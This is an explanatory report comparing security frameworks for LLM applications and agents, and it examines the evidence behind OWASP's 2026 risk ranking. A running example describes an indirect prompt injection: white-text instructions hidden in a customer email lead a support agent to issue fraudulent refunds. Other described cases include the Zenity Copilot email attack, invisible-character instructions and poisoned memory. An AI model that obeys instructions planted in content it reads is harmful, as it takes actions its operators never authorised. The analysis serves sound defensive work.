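# Evaluating security frameworks for LLM applications and AI agents

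## What the frameworks are and what an evaluation must answer

A security framework for AI systems is a published document or knowledge base that organises the security risks of those systems, the measures against them, or both. Developers consult frameworks to find out what can go wrong with their system, and security teams, buyers and auditors use them to decide what to ask for. Many of the newer frameworks concern software built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. An LLM takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM application is any software that sends input to an LLM and uses the output.

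Software had security guidance long before LLMs, but LLM applications needed their own because of one property of the models, which is easiest to see in a particular system.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An online shop might have a customer-support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, and can issue refunds. Each time an email arrives, the shop's software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions (answer politely, refund damaged goods, never refund an order twice), followed by the text of the email and then the order record. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. If its output contains a refund request, ordinary code carries it out.

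Suppose a customer emails the shop to say that a kettle arrived broken. Below the complaint, in white text on a white background, the customer adds that a supervisor has approved full refunds on three earlier orders and that the assistant should pay them at once. Nobody at the shop sees that sentence, but the model receives it with the rest of the email. The developer can put labels around the email to mark it as data, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence. If the model then outputs a request for the three refunds, this is a prompt injection, meaning that text in the model's input has changed its behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. Security specialists call it an indirect prompt injection because the attacker had no direct access to the AI system and only wrote text that the system later processed.

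In SQL injection, a similar attack that is nearly thirty years old, someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database engine cannot treat a value as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs may never get an equivalent fix, because a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to favour their instructions or by marking off the untrusted part of the prompt, but neither method makes it impossible. The post calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can induce it to use on the outsider's behalf.

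David C hedges this argument, which is based on how the models work and not on measurement. But OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit best known for its list of web security risks, gives much the same practical advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, its 2026 guidance is to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

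For the shop, that shifts much of the work from spotting bad emails to securing the refund function. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, the rule bars the assistant from issuing refunds, since customers cannot refund themselves. A shop that wants more than a drafting aid needs ordinary code, outside the model, to decide whether each refund goes through. If the remaining risk is still more than the business can bear, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

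### The vocabulary

The shop's assistant is an agent, which is an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. A tool is a function outside the model that the application allows the model to call. Here, the tools are the order lookup and the refund. An assistant that only drafted replies for staff to send would be an LLM application but not an agent. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes agentic systems as making decisions and acting with reduced human oversight, which creates new openings for an adversary.

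Security writers use "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" loosely, but an evaluator needs to keep them apart. Infosecurity Magazine calls excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than an application's task requires) a threat in one sentence and a vulnerability in the next. A threat is something that could cause harm, such as a fraudster who wants money and can send email. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. The shop has at least two: a model that cannot reliably tell an email from its own instructions, and a refund tool with no limit, which is a case of excessive agency. A risk combines a threat and a vulnerability with a judgment of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

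A mitigation is a measure that a framework recommends against a risk, such as "minimise the permissions of tools". A control is a mitigation precise enough for someone to implement and check. For example, a refund service might reject any payment above £50 unless a named member of staff has approved it, and log every attempt. An auditor could test that rule, but couldn't test "minimise the permissions of tools" until someone had decided how limited the permissions must be.

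Even prompt injection, the best-known term in the field, has more than one definition. David C defines it as the developer's act of joining trusted instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary separated them. By that definition, the shop has the problem from the day it launches the assistant. OWASP's 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is an input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether the user is legitimate or malicious. Counting flawed designs would give a very different total from counting altered outputs at the same companies, so an evaluator has to read a framework's definitions before its numbers.

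### Four kinds of framework

Some frameworks list risks, some list attackers' methods, some list things an organisation should do, and some list controls.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks. OWASP (2026) presents the current edition, the third since 2023, as guidance for identifying and mitigating the most critical risks to applications that run on LLMs. Each entry describes a risk, sketches attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. The 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third, so the shop's developers would know where to look first. They would learn less about how the fraudster would carry out an attack. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) observe in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that the 2025 edition does not aim to classify attackers' tactics and techniques, and so gives limited insight into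 the capabilities an attacker needs.

The main catalogue of attack techniques is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques under sixteen tactics. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as reconnaissance, privilege escalation or exfiltration, and a technique is a method of achieving it. For example, a fraudster might read the shop's engineering blog to learn how it uses AI, then plant the hidden sentence. ATLAS has entries for both steps and lists the second as LLM Prompt Injection. A security team can use such a sequence to plan a test attack or decide what to log. ATLAS does not rank techniques by their importance to the shop, but it labels each one's maturity, from "feasible" to "realized".

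The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a governance process. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) groups an organisation's activities into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers security alongside safety, privacy, fairness and other concerns. At the shop, it would prompt questions that a risk list or an attack catalogue would not, such as who is responsible for a wrong refund and who has the authority to switch the assistant off. It would not supply the £50 limit. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in that profile. NIST is now revising the 2023 framework.

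Limits like the £50 one belong to a control set. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, publishes one called the AI Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet whose version 1.1 contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The matrix assigns duties by role. Under the definitions in *AI Controls Matrix v1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the shop is an "application provider" if it builds the assistant and an "AI customer" if it buys one. Organisations are meant to identify the systems to protect, select the controls that fit their role, put them in place, then check compliance with a questionnaire, according to *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026). However, a "control objective" is not necessarily a control in the strict sense, and some objectives may leave the shop to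 work out the testable rule.

The four kinds overlap. OWASP's entries include mitigations, ATLAS has a section of them, and in September 2026 OWASP announced that it had taken over an Agent Control Standard for enforcing rules on agents while they run. Still, sorting the frameworks helps prevent the common mistake of marking one down for lacking something it was never meant to contain. For example, when Bregkou compared CSA's matrix with NIST's framework and its generative AI profile, 110 of the matrix's 247 control objectives had no counterpart in the NIST documents. Bregkou attributes this to NIST having written risk frameworks, "not control catalogs", and leaving infrastructure security to companion publications. That explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for CSA, whose matrix fills the gap.

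### What is voluntary and what a company can certify

All four examples are voluntary. The OECD catalogue entry *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* notes that the OWASP list imposes no rules or certification requirements. Dhiman points out that NIST's framework has no certification either. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it contains nothing for a company to comply with. Voluntary frameworks can still become expected practice or carry legal weight. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI Act also recognised it as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

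Of the four frameworks, only the AI Controls Matrix has a certification route. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), describes two levels. At Level 1, a company completes a questionnaire about its own service, and no third party audits the answers. An optional automated check earns the company a further badge. CSA still uses the phrase "Level 1 certification", so a buyer who sees it on a supplier's website may be looking at a self-assessment. Level 2 requires an independent assessment. One route extends an existing certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and another builds on ISO/IEC 42001, the corresponding standard for managing AI.

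Companies can also seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001 by itself. Accredited bodies grant it, typically for three years with annual surveillance audits. Dhiman stresses that it covers the organisation's processes, not any particular system, so the shop could hold a valid certificate and still run an assistant that follows a hidden instruction to pay out money. Bregkou describes AIUC-1 as a certification of AI agents' security, safety and reliability. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law.

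A certificate, then, is evidence about the company that holds it. Whether the framework behind the certificate deserves reliance is a separate matter.

### The questions for an evaluator

An evaluation of a framework applies only to the dated version examined, because frameworks change. OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth in its 2025 list and third in its 2026 list, and MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. After choosing a version, an evaluator has eight questions to answer, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

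1. How does the framework organise risks and mitigations? If the shop's developers cannot tell which entry covers a fraudulent refund, they will struggle with everything else in it.
2. What evidence stands behind it, and behind any ranking in particular? A vote among experts and a count of recorded incidents support different claims.
3. How much does it cover? Coverage is the share of a threat list (the set of threats against which someone compares the framework) that the framework addresses, by a stated scoring rule. A percentage without the list and the rule is worthless.
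4. Does it fit agents? The shop loses money through what its assistant does, and guidance that concerns only what a model writes will miss that.
5. Do the categories hold up on real vulnerabilities? Two competent people with the same flaw in front of them should file it in the same place.
6. Do the recommended mitigations work when somebody attacks a system that has them?
7. Can a team use the framework with the people and time it has? Most companies already follow some other standard, so part of the answer lies in the crosswalks, the tables that match one framework's entries to another's.
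8. How far can an evaluator trust other people's assessments? An outside assessment is a judgment of a framework by people who did not write it, which does not make them disinterested: they may sell a product that relies on the framework, or publish a competing one.

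## How frameworks organise risks and mitigations

To use a framework against the kettle email and its hidden request for three refunds, the online shop first has to find where the framework covers that problem. Depending on the framework, it may be under a risk called prompt injection, an attacker's goal, a spreadsheet row about access rights, or guidance on who is responsible for the assistant's mistakes. Each starting point makes some part of the attack easy to overlook.

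### The ten OWASP risks of 2026

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications has the simplest structure of the six frameworks compared here. SC Media, a security trade publication, set out the 2026 order in a summary that it produced in partnership with OWASP. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for monitoring and testing LLM applications, describes each entry in more detail. In plain terms, the ten risks are:

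1. Prompt injection: input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: confidential data reaches a person or a channel that nobody authorised.
3. Excessive agency: the application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, so a bad output can become a damaging action.
4. Supply chain: a model, dataset, software package or other third-party component turns out to be compromised or falsely labelled.
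5. Data and model poisoning: someone corrupts the data or the model itself, and the harmful behaviour may stay dormant until a trigger appears.
6. Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use of the model slows the service, runs up an unsustainable bill or lets outsiders copy the model.
7. Misinformation: the model's output is wrong but credible enough for a person or another program to act on it.
8. Hidden context exposure: outsiders extract or reconstruct material that the application gives the model but does not show to users, such as its instructions and the descriptions of its tools.
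9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: attackers exploit the similarity search that many applications use to choose which documents the model receives.
10. Improper output handling: the application passes the model's output to a browser, a database or another component without validating it.

The entries cover more than their names suggest. According to Respan, sensitive information disclosure covers logs, tool calls and even the timing of responses, as well as the text a user sees. The supply chain entry includes slopsquatting. HackerDNA, a security training company, explains in its guide *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* that coding assistants invent plausible names for software packages, and attackers register those names in advance for malicious packages.

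OWASP has kept the list at ten partly by folding new problems into old entries. Respan reports that instructions hidden in images or audio went into prompt injection, and insecure code from coding assistants into improper output handling, because OWASP thought that thin new categories would fragment the list. Older entries have been merged too. Model theft, a separate entry in 2023, is now part of unbounded consumption, and the concerns of the old entry on insecure plugins are split between excessive agency and supply chain. An evaluator who looked for "model theft" only in the headings would wrongly conclude that OWASP ignores it. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from the security testing firm Citadelo, counts 122 pages in the current document, up from 46, so evaluators now have much more text to search beyond the headings.

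The ten risks also differ in kind. Prompt injection and poisoning are mostly attacker actions, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design fault. One attack can therefore belong under several headings, and one risk can make another worse. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application security tools, notes that OWASP treats hidden context exposure as an amplifier of other risks. For example, if the fraudster got the assistant to reveal the name of its refund tool and the fields it accepts, the next email could target that tool more precisely.

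### The prompt injection entry

The definition of prompt injection covers input from any source. According to Respan, these sources include retrieved documents, tool outputs, images, audio and the assistant's own stored memory, and the input need not be visible or readable to a human. Examples include white text on a white background and the invisible Unicode characters that HackerDNA describes, which can carry instructions past a human reviewer.

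OWASP then divides prompt injection into two types. In Respan's paraphrase, an injection is direct when a user, or someone with the user's access path, supplies the input, and indirect when the model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. The kettle email is an indirect injection if the user is the shop, whose assistant is working through the inbox, but it looks like a direct one if the user is the customer, to whom the assistant is replying. This could matter when the shop commissions a test, because a contractor who agreed to cover only one type might never send the assistant such an email.

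According to Respan, the entry also identifies features that make a deployment more dangerous, including persistent memory and the ability to act. If the shop's assistant keeps notes on customers, it might store the false approval as a fact about this customer, then pay out again next month in response to an email with nothing hidden in it. A test limited to one email and one reply would miss the second payment.

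OWASP's attack scenarios help readers recognise the problem in their own systems. One scenario in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the corresponding entry from the previous edition, is close to the shop's case. An attacker instructs a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails. In another scenario, which has no attacker, a company puts an instruction in a job description to identify AI-generated applications, and an applicant who doesn't know about it triggers it by using an LLM.

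OWASP's advice has changed more than its definition. An earlier SC Media article on OWASP's recommendations describes filters on the model's inputs and outputs, least privilege (giving a component only the access its task needs), and a check that a response is grounded in the correct data, relevant to the input and coherent. A reply confirming the fraudulent refunds might well pass that check, since it would be relevant, coherent and faithful to the email. According to HackerDNA, OWASP begins the prevention advice in its 2026 edition by admitting that no reliable method exists. Citadelo reads the new edition as keeping the filters but demoting them below limits on what a manipulated model can do.

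HackerDNA also reports that the 2026 release includes Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" as a check before deployment. An agent is in danger when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. HackerDNA says that removing any one of the three prevents a high-impact attack. That makes sense for data theft, but it is a poor guide to the refund. If the shop removes the assistant's access to order records so that it no longer reads private data, the fraudster can put the three order numbers in the email, and an unrestricted refund tool will still pay. A shop that used the trifecta as its only test would approve an assistant that an outsider can use to take its money.

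### Where the payment belongs

The excessive agency entry covers the payment itself. Citadelo's example is a tool that summarises a user's email. The tool only needs to read messages, so the ability to send them is excessive functionality. If it can send them as any user, it has excessive permissions, and if it sends them without the user's confirmation, it has excessive autonomy. The shop's refund tool could have all three faults. It might be able to refund old orders when the task concerns only a new complaint, it might use an account that can pay any customer, and it might pay without anyone's approval.

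According to Citadelo's summary, OWASP addresses those faults by advising developers to give the agent fewer tools, limit what each tool can do, run tools with the user's permissions rather than the agent's, and require a person to approve high-impact actions. Respan adds that sensitive calls should go through a policy engine, which is ordinary code that applies fixed rules and checks each request again when it is executed.

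The advice about the user's permissions shows how much interpretation a mitigation can need. Read strictly, it would rule out all refunds, as would the rule of thumb that David C passes on. Read more loosely, it would let the assistant refund orders that belong to the person who sent the email. But the three earlier orders in the kettle email may well be the fraudster's own, and then the looser reading would let every payment through. A developer could apply either version and claim to have followed OWASP. A rule about the payment, like the £50 limit, would stop this fraud, and the shop has to choose the figure.

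One mitigation that fits the attack well is listed under misinformation, where few people would look for help with fraud. Citadelo describes a pattern called "claim-check-act", in which an application generates a claim, verifies it and only then acts on it. Here, the claim is that a supervisor approved the refund. Code outside the model could check the shop's approval records, find no such approval and refuse the refund.

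The main weakness of a ranked list such as OWASP's is that it encourages people to start at the top and stop when time runs out. A team that stopped after the third entry would not reach misinformation, which is seventh. The 2026 edition partly makes up for this, because even its prompt injection entry directs developers towards limiting the damage. The list treats the model as a component of an application, and OWASP covers models that act through tools in a companion list for agentic applications.

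### The attack as a sequence of steps

Attack catalogues arrange the events of an attack in order. In MITRE's ATLAS, the LLM Prompt Injection technique has an indirect variant for instructions that arrive inside other content. A separate technique covers hiding such instructions, for instance by matching the text colour to the background. Later steps can include using an agent's tools and causing the victim financial harm.

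ATLAS links its techniques to mitigations and case studies. Each mitigation is a general measure with a list of the techniques it counters. Mitigations for agents include human approval of actions and restrictions on tool calls that involve untrusted data. Each case study breaks down a real attack or a researchers' demonstration into a series of techniques. In one, from 2024, the security company Zenity targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The researchers sent an email that Copilot would later retrieve, so that an employee who asked for a supplier's bank details to make a transfer would get the attacker's details instead. The shop's situation is similar, except that its assistant can issue a refund itself, while a person still had to make the transfer in Zenity's scenario.

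ATLAS describes the behaviour of adversaries, so it does not readily cover accidents. If the assistant misread an order record and refunded an honest customer twice, the shop would lose money just as it would to the fraudster, but nobody would have used an attack technique. The job applicant in OWASP's scenario is a similar case. A team that used ATLAS alone might build good defences against attackers but do nothing to prevent the duplicate refund. The team would also have to turn each general mitigation into a specific rule for its own system.

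*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a more finely divided catalogue. The December 2025 release has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for reaching them and 112 subtechniques. A fourth level, procedures, is the exact steps and tools of an attack. Cisco does not try to list them all because there are so many and they change so fast.

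Cisco's scheme places prompt injection under an objective called Goal Hijacking. The white text is probably a procedure, since Cisco's examples of procedures include formatting changes that help an attack evade detection. A tester using Cisco's catalogue would therefore find the category of the attack but would still have to think of the white text.

Cisco's numbering places each technique under one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques serve several. Their example is detection evasion, which is listed under Supply Chain Compromise but helps with nearly every other objective. The kettle email could also fit under a second objective, impersonation. Cisco lists false identity claims in a prompt as a method of attack there, and a sentence that invokes a supervisor's authority comes close to that. Cisco suggests that organisations choose their tests by picking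 the objectives that matter most to them. A team that picked only one of the two objectives that fit the email might not test for everything the email does.

Cisco combines this catalogue with lists of other dangers. One list covers 25 categories of harmful content, such as hate speech and unauthorised medical advice. It is little help against the kettle email, because a polite message confirming a refund contains nothing offensive or dangerous for a filter to catch. Another list covers 14 threats involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and includes warning signs, severity levels and recommended mitigations. Some of these threats mislead a model into making unintended tool calls, as happens at the shop. A shop that connected its refund tool another way could easily skip the MCP list, even though its assistant has the same weakness.

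The first release of the main catalogue was less complete on mitigations. Chang and colleagues say that each objective can be matched to controls that prevent, detect or correct a problem, but that the release does not do this comprehensively. They connect Goal Hijacking to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime's provisions on illegal access, data interference and system interference. That might help the shop's lawyers describe what the fraudster did, but its developers would still need to look elsewhere for the rule that blocks the payment.

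### Who has to act

Someone at the shop has to be responsible for that rule, and attack catalogues give little guidance on who. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers such matters directly. Dhiman describes it as outcome-based rather than prescriptive, meaning it sets out results for an organisation to achieve and leaves the methods open. For the assistant, the "govern" function would mean documenting who is responsible for its risks. Under "map", the shop would record what the assistant is for and who can send it text. "Measure" includes evaluating its security, and "manage" includes deciding how to respond to the results.

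The Generative AI Profile is more specific. It includes information security as one of its twelve risk areas and covers both direct and indirect prompt injection there. Its suggested actions include testing for prompt injection through red-teaming, in which people stage attacks on their own organisation's system. The shop would therefore learn what kind of test to run, but not what result counts as a pass. The main danger of organising guidance around governance is that an organisation can complete the paperwork without securing the system. The shop could appoint an owner, fill in a risk register and hold regular reviews without anyone noticing that the refund tool accepts any amount.

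NIST has started two projects that could make its guidance more technically detailed. The first is a set of AI overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST proposed the AI overlays in an August 2025 concept paper, with separate use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The second project is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft of it in December 2025. Neither document was final guidance, so a buyer should check NIST's latest version and its status before writing either into a contract.

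Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) assigns work according to a company's relation to the model. Google introduced it in 2023 as six broad principles, such as extending an organisation's existing threat detection to AI. Google later added a risk map, which is more useful for the shop than the principles. It shows an AI system as connected components, from the training data through the model to the application. For each risk, the map marks where it enters the system, where it becomes visible and where someone can mitigate it. The kettle attack would start as prompt injection and end as "rogue actions", Google's term for unintended actions that a model carries out through tools.

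Google divides responsibility for its controls between model creators and model consumers. The shop builds on somebody else's model, so it is a consumer, and restricting the refund tool is its job, not the model supplier's. Settling this early helps, because each party might otherwise leave the problem to the other. The map is much less useful for anything outside the AI system. Whether a refund needs approval at £50 or £500 depends on the shop's margins and experience of fraud, which a diagram of models and data stores doesn't cover.

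The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix divides the work among more roles, including cloud providers and model providers. Google's "consumer" corresponds to "application provider" in the matrix, so people who use both frameworks have to translate between the two sets of roles.

The control objectives relevant to the kettle attack are spread across several of the matrix's 18 domains, including identity and access management, application security, model security and logging. This suits a large company, where different teams own those areas and each can work through its own objectives. But no team has to trace the attack from the incoming email to the payment. The access team could show that the refund service has its own account, and the logging team could show that every transaction is recorded, but the assistant could still pay the fraudster.

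### How a team can check the result

The most direct check would be for someone at the shop to send a complaint email containing the hidden sentence to a test copy of the system. They should record both whether the model's output contained a request for the three refunds and whether the refund service accepted it. If the model made the request and the service refused, the prompt injection succeeded but the fraud failed. A report that recorded only the lack of a payment would not show how much the shop now depends on a single rule.

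OWASP supports this kind of test, though much of the method is outside the Top 10. Its 2025 entry on prompt injection recommends regular penetration tests that treat the model as an untrusted user. Respan refers readers to two companion documents, the AI Testing Guide and the GenAI Red Teaming Guide, for the procedure. OWASP refers developers to its Application Security Verification Standard, which has roughly 350 requirements, for ordinary web weaknesses in output handling. An evaluator who judges the Top 10 by itself may find it vague about testing, but a team that adopts it can also use these other documents, though they add to the reading.

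Respan's advice on what a test can cover is sensible, though the company sells red-teaming and so has an interest in persuading companies to test. A tester can check for prompt injection by sending messages to the assistant, but checking for poisoned data or a compromised supplier requires access to the systems used to build it. Respan recommends that testers label any category they could not reach as untested rather than passed. Otherwise, a test of the shop's assistant through its email address could appear to show that it passed on all ten OWASP risks when only some were examined.

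ATLAS and Cisco's catalogue are good sources of attacks to try. Chang and colleagues suggest using Cisco's objectives and techniques as templates for test cases, including tests that combine an attack with a harmful output, such as a jailbreak (an attempt to get a model past its safety rules) that aims to produce malware. A team could build a similar test from an ATLAS case study. The team also has to decide what counts as a pass. For the shop, a pass could mean that the assistant resists the injection or that no unauthorised refund goes through, and ordinary code can enforce only the second standard.

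The other frameworks rely more on examining the organisation. The AI Controls Matrix uses a questionnaire and, at the higher level of certification, an independent assessment. SAIF includes a self-assessment that turns a company's answers about its practices into a list of risks to consider. Under NIST's framework, the organisation chooses its own measurements. These methods can uncover problems that an attack test would miss, such as nobody reading the refund logs. But a questionnaire answer that "tool permissions are restricted" is only as reliable as the respondent's knowledge of the refund tool, and a test with the kettle email might disprove it in a few minutes.

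### The six frameworks compared

A team that uses more than one of these frameworks has to match their entries. OWASP's 2025 edition linked to other frameworks within each entry. The 2026 edition instead has a single appendix, which Invicti says maps the ten risks to specified versions of nine frameworks. These include ATLAS, both NIST documents and the AI Controls Matrix, but not SAIF or Cisco's framework. OWASP has also released an Industry Framework Crosswalk to connect its guidance with established security, risk and compliance frameworks. Matched entries cover related subjects but are not necessarily interchangeable, since one may be an attack and the other a management duty.

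The table below sets out those differences for the versions discussed above.

| Framework | Unit of organisation | Intended user | Form of mitigation | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Ranked risk | Developers, architects, security teams and security executives | Recommendations within each entry | Adversarial testing, with procedures in companion guides |
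| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic and technique | Security teams that plan for, simulate or detect attacks | General measures linked to techniques | No set procedure; techniques and case studies can supply tests |
| NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | Management function and outcome, with risk areas in the profile | Organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI | Outcomes and suggested actions | The organisation's own measurements; no certification |
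| Google's SAIF | Risk, placed on a map of system components | Model creators and model consumers | Controls assigned to one or both roles | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Control objective within a domain | Providers and customers, by role, and their auditors | Control objectives, some of which need a more exact rule | Questionnaire or independent assessment |
| Cisco's framework, December 2025 | Attacker's objective, technique and subtechnique | Developers, security staff, business teams and compliance staff | Incomplete in the main catalogue; specific advice for MCP and supply chain threats | Techniques as templates for test cases |

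## Checking the evidence behind a ranking

Ranking risks is a stronger claim than listing them. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks excessive agency third and misinformation seventh in 2026, so the online shop's developers will probably secure the refund tool before they worry about whether the assistant's statements are true. That order is worth following only if good evidence supports it. OWASP's list is a good one to check because two of its leaders have published the data and most of the reasoning behind the latest ranking.

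### From a ChatGPT draft to the 2026 edition

Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, describes its origin in a chapter of the same name in his O'Reilly book on LLM security. In spring 2023 he was collecting papers and blog posts about LLM vulnerabilities and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few examples from OWASP's list of web risks and asked it to draft a top ten for LLMs in a similar format. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the first OWASP Top 10 in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him, and OWASP set up a project with an eight-week plan for a first version, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company.

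This history shows how little evidence there was at the start, though it doesn't discredit the current list, which many people have since rewritten. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list was first created, and that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to influence the ranking. The 2023 and 2025 editions relied on practitioners' judgment alone.

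An edition's name doesn't reliably indicate its date. The 2025 edition is dated 18 November 2024, and OWASP dates its page for the 2026 edition 3 August 2026. Eric (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, that on 12 August the project's main page still presented the 2025 list as the latest. A contract signed that week requiring compliance with "the current OWASP Top 10" could have referred to either list.

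### How votes and incidents became a ranking

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) explains the method in detail. Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros co-leads the list with Wilson. They describe the paper as exploratory work by two members of the working group. They also say that it does not represent OWASP's position and that no independent reviewer has checked it yet.

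The 20 candidate risks were the ten entries of the 2025 list, four narrower risks that the working group folded into one of those ten, and six new risks that the group is tracking but kept off the published list. The 2026 edition therefore contains the ten subjects of 2025 in a new order, not the ten highest-scoring candidates. The experts ranked two of the excluded new risks in the top ten, with persistent memory poisoning fourth and the exploitation of MCP tool interfaces seventh.

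OWASP may have had a good reason to leave out risks involving tools and lasting memory. The project leads, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), say these risks belong in the separate list for agentic applications. Still, a shop whose assistant keeps notes on its customers should know that the voters considered poisoned memory more important than most of the risks that made the top ten.

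About 29 voters scored each candidate for importance, but OWASP announced that "hundreds of AI security experts" had contributed to the edition. Both figures could be right if hundreds of people helped with the text and only the voters determined the order of the risks. An evaluator would also want to know how OWASP found the voters and how many of them sell protection against the risks they ranked.

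The incident data began as 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Of those, 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV) and read like engineering notes about product flaws. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI, and read like news summaries. Three LLMs (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every record to one of the 20 candidates or marked it as out of scope. A statistical model then estimated how often each kind of incident occurs, allowing for the LLMs' labelling mistakes.

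Lambros and Wilson put the vote and the incident rates on a common scale, then combined them with a weight of 75% for the vote and 25% for the incidents. The weights can change the order of the ranking. For example, if one risk scores 2 on the vote and -0.5 on incidents, and a second scores 0.5 on the vote and 2 on incidents, the first ranks higher at 75/25, by 1.375 to 0.875, but the second ranks higher at 50/50, by 1.25 to 0.75.

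The 75/25 split does not come from a calculation. In the 2026 edition, the project leads say that the list is a consensus product and that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgment. That is reasonable, but it means that the ranking is still mostly an opinion survey. The vote alone placed three of the ten risks (data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption) because the incident records could not support an estimate for them.

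### Precision, recall and the corrected count

A labeller can make two kinds of mistake, and they distort a count in opposite directions. Precision is the share of the records labelled as a given risk that really belong there. Recall is the share of the records that really belong there that the labeller found. With both figures, one can estimate the true number of cases:

true cases = labelled cases × precision ÷ recall

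Suppose the labeller files 100 records under some risk, with 13% precision and 50% recall. Only 13 of the labels are correct, and those 13 are half of all the real cases, so the real total is 26. Correcting the count for low precision removes the 87 wrong labels, and correcting it for low recall adds the 13 missed cases.

The paper makes two errors in describing how precision affects the correction. It first describes "large upward corrections" for entries with low precision, which is backwards. The next section correctly describes a downward correction for entries with a precision above 50%, but then describes the correction below 50% as "larger than the reading itself". Low precision cannot cause that, because at most 100 wrong labels can be removed from 100. Only low recall could produce such a correction. The errors may be confined to the prose, and the authors have published their code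 and data, so a statistician could check which way the model adjusts.

Precision was 93% for prompt injection and supply chain, 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, where about seven of every eight labels were wrong. The paper uses the 2025 numbering, in which LLM03 is supply chain. In the 2026 list, LLM03 is excessive agency, so a reader using that list would take the 93% as the precision for excessive agency and trust the data on agents far too much.

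Some of the figures come from very few checks. One of the narrower risks, a way of undoing a model's safety training through fine-tuning, had a single observation of precision. The estimate was 33%, with a 90% interval from 3% to 78%.

The AIAAIC data is the weakest part of the evidence. All 323 hand checks of precision used records from the vulnerability databases, so for AIAAIC the model starts from an assumed precision that averages 50%. For 16 of the 20 candidates, it also had no direct measurement of recall in AIAAIC and assumed roughly 1%. Lambros and Wilson call this assumption conservative, but in the simple formula, a precision of 50% and a recall of 1% turn each labelled record into 50 true cases. The actual model uses ranges of values, so it won't multiply by exactly 50, but a handful of news stories could still strongly influence the incident ranking.

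### Who checked the labels

Precision and recall both require reference labels. Here, the project's author alone labelled the 1,200 incidents used as the reference set, and he also reviewed the labelling rules and the statistics. For each incident, he recorded a label before seeing the models' votes, then looked at the votes and made a final decision.

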